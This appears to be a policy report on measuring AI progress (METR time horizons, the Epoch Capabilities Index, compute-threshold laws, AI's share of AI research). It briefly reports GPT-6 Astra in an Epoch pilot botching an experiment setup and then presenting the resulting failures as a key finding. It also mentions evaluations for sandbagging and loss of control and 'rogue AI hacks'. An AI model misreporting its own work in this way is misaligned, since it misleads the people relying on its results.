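People with opposite views on AI cite the chart. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists use it to argue that human-level AI is close, and safety advocates use it to argue that catastrophe is close. The article also reports that some chief executives have changed strategy because they believe AI might replace whole departments. The chart does not measure any of these things. In government, the British institute has adopted the method for its hacking tests, and Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*.

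The time horizon has mainly been used for forecasting. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of rapid progress, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Others have used it to argue against fast forecasts. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) took this as strong evidence against AI 2027's curve, which showed four hours by the end of that year. That month, ryan_greenblatt (2025) used the doubling times in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* to conclude that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, and that a much sharper jump had not happened.

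Forecasts based on the chart have since tended to be too slow. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of one working week is already near 40. Kwa and colleagues had projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach that length in the middle of 2027.

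AI companies have let METR test some models before release. METR evaluated GPT-5 this way with OpenAI, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the work as an assessment of whether that model or its near successors could cause a catastrophic loss of control. The time horizon was one piece of evidence, alongside checks for deliberate underperformance and OpenAI's answers to a list of questions. METR's public series of time horizons doesn't cover every model. Each measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and in mid-2026 METR's page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a figure.

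Anthropic's safety policy has a rule that comes close to using the trend. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises one threshold as met when overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra argues from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company has already crossed it. A series of time horizon measurements could help show such a doubling in pace, but the threshold is a rate of progress, not a number of hours, and METR cannot enforce it.

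In terms of the five links, the chart provides a fairly good and usually prompt measure of the trend on checkable software tasks. It doesn't set a level at which anyone must act, and a legal limit in hours would be awkward to write. If a regulator had set a three-hour limit in 2025, GPT-5 would have been under it on METR's original tasks, at 2 hours 18 minutes, and over it on the revised ones, at 3 hours 34 minutes.

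## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

METR has to write and time new tasks whenever the old ones become too easy for models. The research group Epoch AI avoids much of that work by combining existing benchmarks, many of them built by others, into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How a benchmark wears out

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 about 86% in 2023. By late 2024 the leading models scored slightly above 90%, leaving almost no room for improvement. Some of the official answers are wrong, so even a perfect model would not reach 100%.

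A benchmark can also be too hard to be informative. GPT-2 was much better than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Each benchmark can therefore compare models only within a certain range of capability. Even if capability rises steadily, scores on a single benchmark will barely move at first, then rise quickly, then level off.

### How the index joins benchmarks

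Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors work there. The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = sigmoid(a × (C − D))

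The index uses METR's curve with a benchmark's difficulty in place of a task's length, so a model whose capability equals that difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose that models P and Q take an easy test and a hard test, while model R takes only the hard one.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 27% | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| R | not taken | 73% | 4 |

We can work out the last column by giving the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. P scored 50% on it, so P's capability is also 0. Q scored 88%, which is sigmoid(2), so Q's capability is 2. Q scored 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. P is two units below that difficulty and scored 27% on the hard test, which is sigmoid(−1), so the test's slope is 0.5. R scored 73% on the hard test, which is sigmoid(1). With a slope of 0.5, R must be two units above the test's difficulty,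 at 4.

The formula now predicts that R would score 98% on the easy test. R is as far above Q as Q is above P on the common scale, but on the easy test R would be 10 points above Q, while Q would be 38 points above P. The calculation works because P and Q took both tests. If P had taken only the easy test and Q only the hard one, there would be no way to compare their scores.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. There are far more scores than unknowns, so no set of values fits exactly, and a program finds the values that give the smallest errors. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise of the best scores over time is a result rather than an assumption.

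Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model. It also gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Epoch could therefore say in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### The zero and the unit

The predicted scores in the example would stay the same if we added 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. The data don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so someone has to choose both.

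Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The Celsius scale similarly has two fixed points, the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that only differences between scores and changes in the rate of growth are meaningful. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

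The slopes affect how long a benchmark stays useful. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on the index. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the best models would cross that range in two and a half years on WeirdML and in 11 months on ARC-AGI.

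Epoch says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability*, an online essay, correctly objects that the size of the steps comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Someone could stretch the top of the scale, change the shape of the curves to match, and fit the same scores equally well, which would make recent progress look faster. The best defence of Epoch's scale is that one simple curve fits many different benchmarks fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains about 81% of the variation on average.

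### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI used the index to test whether progress had sped up. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit placed the break at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. Epoch's headline figure is a 90% acceleration.

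Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data to see how far the result depended on a few models. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how strongly the comparison penalised the added complexity. Some acceleration is likely, but its size is uncertain. The early scores are also imprecise, with a 90% interval for GPT-4 from 115 to 133. Epoch didn't test a smooth exponential curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

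Epoch connects the acceleration with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. But OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, after the latest date in Epoch's interval. The mismatch may come from Epoch's method, which fits two lines that have to meet. This would put the break too early if reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth. In April 2026 Epoch found such a jump, followed by growth two to three times as fast as among other models.

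Other measures mostly agree:

- METR's time horizon sped up by 40% around October 2024, by Epoch's estimate.
- Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average.
- Of the four measures in Epoch's April 2026 analysis, only one based on WeirdML showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

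These measures cover many of the same models and mostly test mathematics and programming, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

### The scores in November 2026

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The table lists some of the scores.

| Model | Released | Score |
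|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. If scores had risen 14 points a year from GPT-5's, they would have reached about 168 by the time Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so the new model is well above the trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released later that month, roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

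Small differences between scores don't mean much. Epoch recalculates all the scores together as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in an earlier analysis.

### What a single score hides

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that graders use the checklist they would apply to an employee's work, and that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task to the model. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%.

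At 65%, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output length limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that only checks final answers would rarely test for this kind of misjudgement.

Epoch tested six models in November, including newer versions of both leaders. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model scored about five points higher than its earlier one on the index but no higher on Epoch's work tasks.

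Models can reach the same overall score with different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's separate index for mathematics but 164 on the one for software, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the scores. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

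Epoch's test doesn't establish that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but reports that it is weak at software engineering. An employer choosing between the two models would learn more by testing both on its own tasks than by comparing their index scores.

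### What a government could learn from it

The index is most useful to a government for detecting changes in the speed of progress. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months. But the method often gives false alarms, so a detection is a reason to investigate and would make a poor automatic trigger for a legal limit.

The index also helps show how quickly a rule based on training compute goes out of date. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If so, each year's models trained just below a fixed compute threshold will be more capable than the last. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on three families of Meta's Llama models, with results ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

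A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the index doesn't measure safeguards or how a model tends to behave when unobserved. A specialised model can score low overall and still be very capable in a hazardous field. Epoch's separate hacking index uses many tests that the general index leaves out, so a government worried about cyberattacks should check it first. Lawmakers setting a legal limit on the general index would also need a reason to choose, say, 180 points over 175, and the scale doesn't provide one.

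Developers can influence the results by training for particular benchmarks or by publishing only their best scores. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective publishing by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but it admits that training for benchmarks can make some models look better than they are. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more than others do, which would make the index understate those models' distance from the frontier.

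The public index also leaves out models that nobody outside their developer has tested. Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes unreleased models. This could show faster progress before Epoch has any data, and it is relevant to the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for a doubling in the pace of progress. But outsiders have to trust Anthropic's choice of benchmarks and its decisions about what to publish. They also can't convert its scores into Epoch's unless the two versions have enough models and benchmarks in common, just as P and Q had to take both tests in the example.

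## Laws that make developers report large training runs

Developers can estimate a model's training compute when they choose its size and the amount of training data, months before there is anything to test. The main laws on frontier AI therefore use training compute to decide which developers must report to a government.

### Estimating the size of a training run

The usual approximation for pretraining is:

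C = 6ND

Training compute in FLOP, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. To predict one token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

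For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and below the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws. For models that use only part of the network for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

Reinforcement learning adds to the total. The model uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token of its attempts, and about six more to learn from it. The model in the example would have to generate and learn from about 20 trillion such tokens to bring its total to 10²⁶ FLOP.

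A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is hard to hide. It would take nearly four months on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed, and renting the chips at $2 each per hour would cost about $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is easier to overlook because it needs only a tenth of the chips for the same period.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what officials should aim for if they revise the law's trigger. Developers should if possible know before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outsiders can see a large data centre without knowing how much of its computing went into a particular model.

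### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden introduced the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in an executive order in October 2023. Developers planning or carrying out a larger run had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the model's parameters from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, which gave officials a second way to notice a large run.

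The reports were confidential. The order set no penalty of its own and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed the order, and that this threshold has no strong technical basis. State legislators adopted it anyway, so it is still in use even though the order has been revoked.

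### The European Union's AI Act

A developer that wants to offer a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, or of learning that it will. The total includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

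A developer can contest the presumption by trying to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains. The Commission's AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026.

Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign the code send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other harm, such as damage to health or property. CSIS notes that the code also requires outside evaluation, unless the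 model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find adequate experts.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, and the Act provides for a public list of systemic-risk models, but the full safety reports stay with the AI Office.

These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, run its own evaluations of a model and order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

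### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an existing model.

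Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must send the office an assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to the National Law Review. Neither the EU Act nor the other American state laws had previously required such regular reports on internal deployment.

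The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports. The California Legislature exempted the incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year from 2027. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation (as the law firm Steptoe notes), which is less than a day's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

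SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. It doesn't set a safety standard. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended more transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies.

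New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An early version covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, but amendments in March 2026 replaced the act's definitions with California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

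Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in mid-2026, and according to CSIS it is the only one of the three that requires outside evaluation. California's legislators had added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. New York's legislators had also dropped their audit requirement, after fierce opposition.

### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration opposes state AI rules that it considers burdensome. In 2025 Congress discussed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to block one. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework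 that would override state laws.

When Moses (2026) reviewed the situation in mid-November in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Congress hadn't passed such a law, SB 53 was still in force, and the task force was still targeting California's laws. A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would use the same threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ FLOP. The disagreement is therefore more about which government should make the rules, and how strict they should be, than about which models they should cover.

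The federal government has meanwhile responded to what particular models can do. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected users after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then considered requiring a review of such models before release. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary, CSIS reports, and a later White House accord with AI companies is also voluntary. On 12 June, however, the government imposed a binding restriction, using export controls to block non-citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The restriction did not depend on how much computation had gone into the models.

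### Too many models and too few

Legislators chose a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to single out a handful of systems. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to exceed it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will be well behind the frontier by then, but their developers will still have to report on catastrophic risk.

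In May 2026, CSIS found only three models in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about 15 trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These are estimates, and the true numbers may be higher because AI companies seldom publish their training compute.

Conversely, a very capable model can stay below the reporting threshold if its ability comes from better training methods or from extra computation when the model is used, which training thresholds don't count. Developers can also distil a large model into a smaller one that keeps much of its ability.

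The best evidence yet that this is already happening came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Some used much less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

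McCandlish clarified in a follow-up, discussed in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This rules out the explanation that Anthropic had merely moved computation from pretraining to a later stage of training. But nobody outside the company can check the figure, and McCandlish didn't say which models were below the threshold.

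The disclosure surprised people who follow the subject closely. Vladimir_Nesov had estimated that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In the comments on that post, Nesov now thinks that several of them used less than 10²⁶. Outside estimates can evidently be wrong by a factor of three or more, which is a serious problem for a law that depends on a factor of ten. Anthropic also seems to have expected larger runs. In early 2025 it told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a message that Simon Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

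SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic as a company. "Most" implies that at least one of the year's models was above the threshold, and one is enough to make a company a frontier developer, which must publish a safety framework. But the law requires transparency reports only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without them.

Raising the threshold would spare developers of unremarkable models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. This is a good argument for the European approach, which lets regulators add a dangerous model below the threshold and lets developers contest the treatment of a harmless one above it. Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

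### Keeping, lowering or replacing the line

The best defence of a compute threshold is that it is only used to select developers for closer scrutiny. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer only has to do some paperwork. This defence works for reporting duties, but it would be much weaker for a cap on training compute, where a mistake could block a useful model or let a dangerous one through.

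McCandlish still wants a compute threshold, and says Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American one to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. That would match the European threshold and, according to the May estimates, add about 15 models to the three already covered. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than most.

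A lower threshold would also go out of date. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a tenfold reduction in the threshold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. Even if it fell threefold a year, the reduction would make up for only about two years. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold or give an agency the power to do it. The European Commission can already amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. For its first review, it asked for public comments by 1 June 2026.

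Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doubts that any limit on single training runs will track capability for long. He thinks a developer that did not restrict its internal research might stay at the frontier without training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But he considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

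Vladimir_Nesov is less pessimistic about the reporting threshold. If Anthropic's original Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods that became available later in 2026 cut the requirement to a third, another model as capable as Fable 5 would still need 10²⁶, and one at the level of Fable 5.2 would need more. Both the original compute estimate and the size of the cut are guesses, so the argument shows only that a low figure for most Claude models doesn't establish how much compute the most capable ones need.

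If single training runs matter less and total research matters more, a law could count a developer's spending. Several bills have included versions of this, as the table shows.

| Law or proposal | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the AI Office |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP; the strictest duties also require $500 million in annual revenue |
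| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in computing costs, or fine-tuning with 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (not passed) | over $5 million in computing costs for one model and over $100 million for all models in 12 months |
| Proposed California ballot measure | several tests of size, including over $500 million a year on AI research and development |

The Michigan bill seems to respond to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only about $6 million. CSIS points out that the work behind R1 probably cost much more in total, since hundreds of experiments preceded the final run. Michigan's second test would count those experiments. The ballot proposal, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, goes further by counting all research spending, so a developer couldn't avoid that test by training more efficiently.

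A spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory that has no products to sell. Under SB 53, such a company avoids the strictest duties, however large its training runs, because it has no revenue. The drawbacks of a spending test are mostly practical. Companies publish annual accounts after they have spent the money, large technology groups can classify the same work as research or as ordinary product development, and $500 million buys more computation each year as chips improve. The test would also count spending on safety research, which a government presumably doesn't want to discourage.

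Maldonado would prefer that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. That would be closer to what legislators care about, but a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would qualify. The most workable rule would probably use compute or spending to determine who has to report early, and capability tests to determine what those developers have to do next.

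### Reports without a speed limit

None of these laws sets a pace for AI development. A developer that crosses 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP has to file documents, but it can start a run ten times as large the next day. The laws do provide evidence, some of it early. The EU's notice can arrive before a run ends, and California's quarterly assessments cover models that have not been released to customers.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure also gives a company's promises some legal force, although the company decides what to promise. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so if it promises to delay a model in certain circumstances, the Attorney General can penalise it for breaking that promise.

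Moses writes that companies' risk reports have consistently underestimated threats and left out important information. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, September 2026) reported that SB 53 hadn't covered a hack involving OpenAI. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Lowering the threshold might not be enough to fix this, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and hacks by AI systems may well not cause either.

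The EU has the strongest power to act, since the Commission can order a model off the market. Such an order could reduce a company's income and make the company more cautious about its next release, but it wouldn't stop the company from training the next model or from using the withdrawn one for research outside Europe.

Proposals to directly control the pace of AI progress appeared in late 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that includes audits, risk assessments, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for compulsory safety standards, independent testing during training, emergency shutdown orders, and state power to cap the development and use of self-improving AI. Legislators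 have since introduced bills, including SB 27, which would limit the computing power companies devote to AI research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

Even if these proposals pass, they may take effect too slowly to keep up with the technology. Moses notes that California laws ordinarily take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent or the state uses another route, such as the budget. A cap passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would therefore begin in January 2028.

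## Measuring how much AI contributes to building AI

Enforcing a law that caps self-improving AI requires a way to measure how much AI is improving itself, and in 2026 this became the most closely watched quantity in the field. People did most of the work on the models behind the trends described so far, such as the 14 points a year on the Epoch index. If AI now speeds up the research, extrapolating from past scores will underestimate future ones.

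By the spring, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought this could be the start of an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. By the summer, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were citing the prospect of an acceleration as a reason to prepare for slower development. Their statement, which Clark reprints in full, says the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research".

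### Code, tasks and speed

Three figures are easy to confuse: the share of code AI writes, the share of research tasks AI leads, and the increase in the overall speed of research.

The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure to count and usually the highest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's new code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports that the multiple was over 45 in the third quarter. If the definitions match, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months. Research can hardly have sped up that much, so the main change was probably that code became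 very easy to produce.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers who use AI to write 90% of their code might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code.

The share of tasks that AI leads covers more of the work, including designing experiments and interpreting results. But someone has to decide what counts as a task and whether AI led it.

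The speed of research matters most for forecasts and is the hardest to measure. One approach is to survey staff. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research employees in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) sharply criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic's summary of that survey also counted a missing answer as a "no".

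Even an honest answer can mislead, because AI changes which work people choose to do. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on those errors, so the company did not gain four years of research. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog makes the same objection to the "fraction of work done by AIs" in general.

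Controlled tests give more reliable numbers, but only for single steps in building AI. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

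Anthropic found a smaller advantage in choosing what to do next. It chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong direction, and asked models to suggest a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement overall.

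### How a slow step limits the total

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, including waiting, with each step starting only after the last one ends. AI then takes over 90% of the coding and does that part almost instantly.

| Step | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | 15 | 15 |
| Writing code | 40 | 4 |
| Running experiments | 25 | 25 |
| Checking code and results | 20 | 20 |
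| Total | 100 | 64 |

Coding is ten times as fast, but the project is only 100/64, or about 1.6, times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code in no time, the other steps would still take 60 hours, so faster coding could never raise the speed-up above 1.67. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the step took (0.4 in the example), and s is how many times faster that step has become (10).

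The gain shrinks further if people have more code to check. If checking rises from 20 to 35 hours, the project takes 79 hours and is only about 1.3 times as fast as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was producing so much code. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chatbot site.

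If AI also cuts checking to 2 hours, the whole project takes 46 hours, which is 2.2 times as fast as originally. Running experiments then takes the most time, and that depends on computing power. The example assumes that researchers do the same project as before. If code takes less time to write, they might test ten ideas where they used to test two, and the table would understate the gain.

### Anthropic's three measurements

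In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measurements that every frontier developer could publish, and gave its own figures. Its paper, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how the company divides its computing power. Jack Clark, who had argued in 2021 that governments should monitor AI, set the direction of the work.

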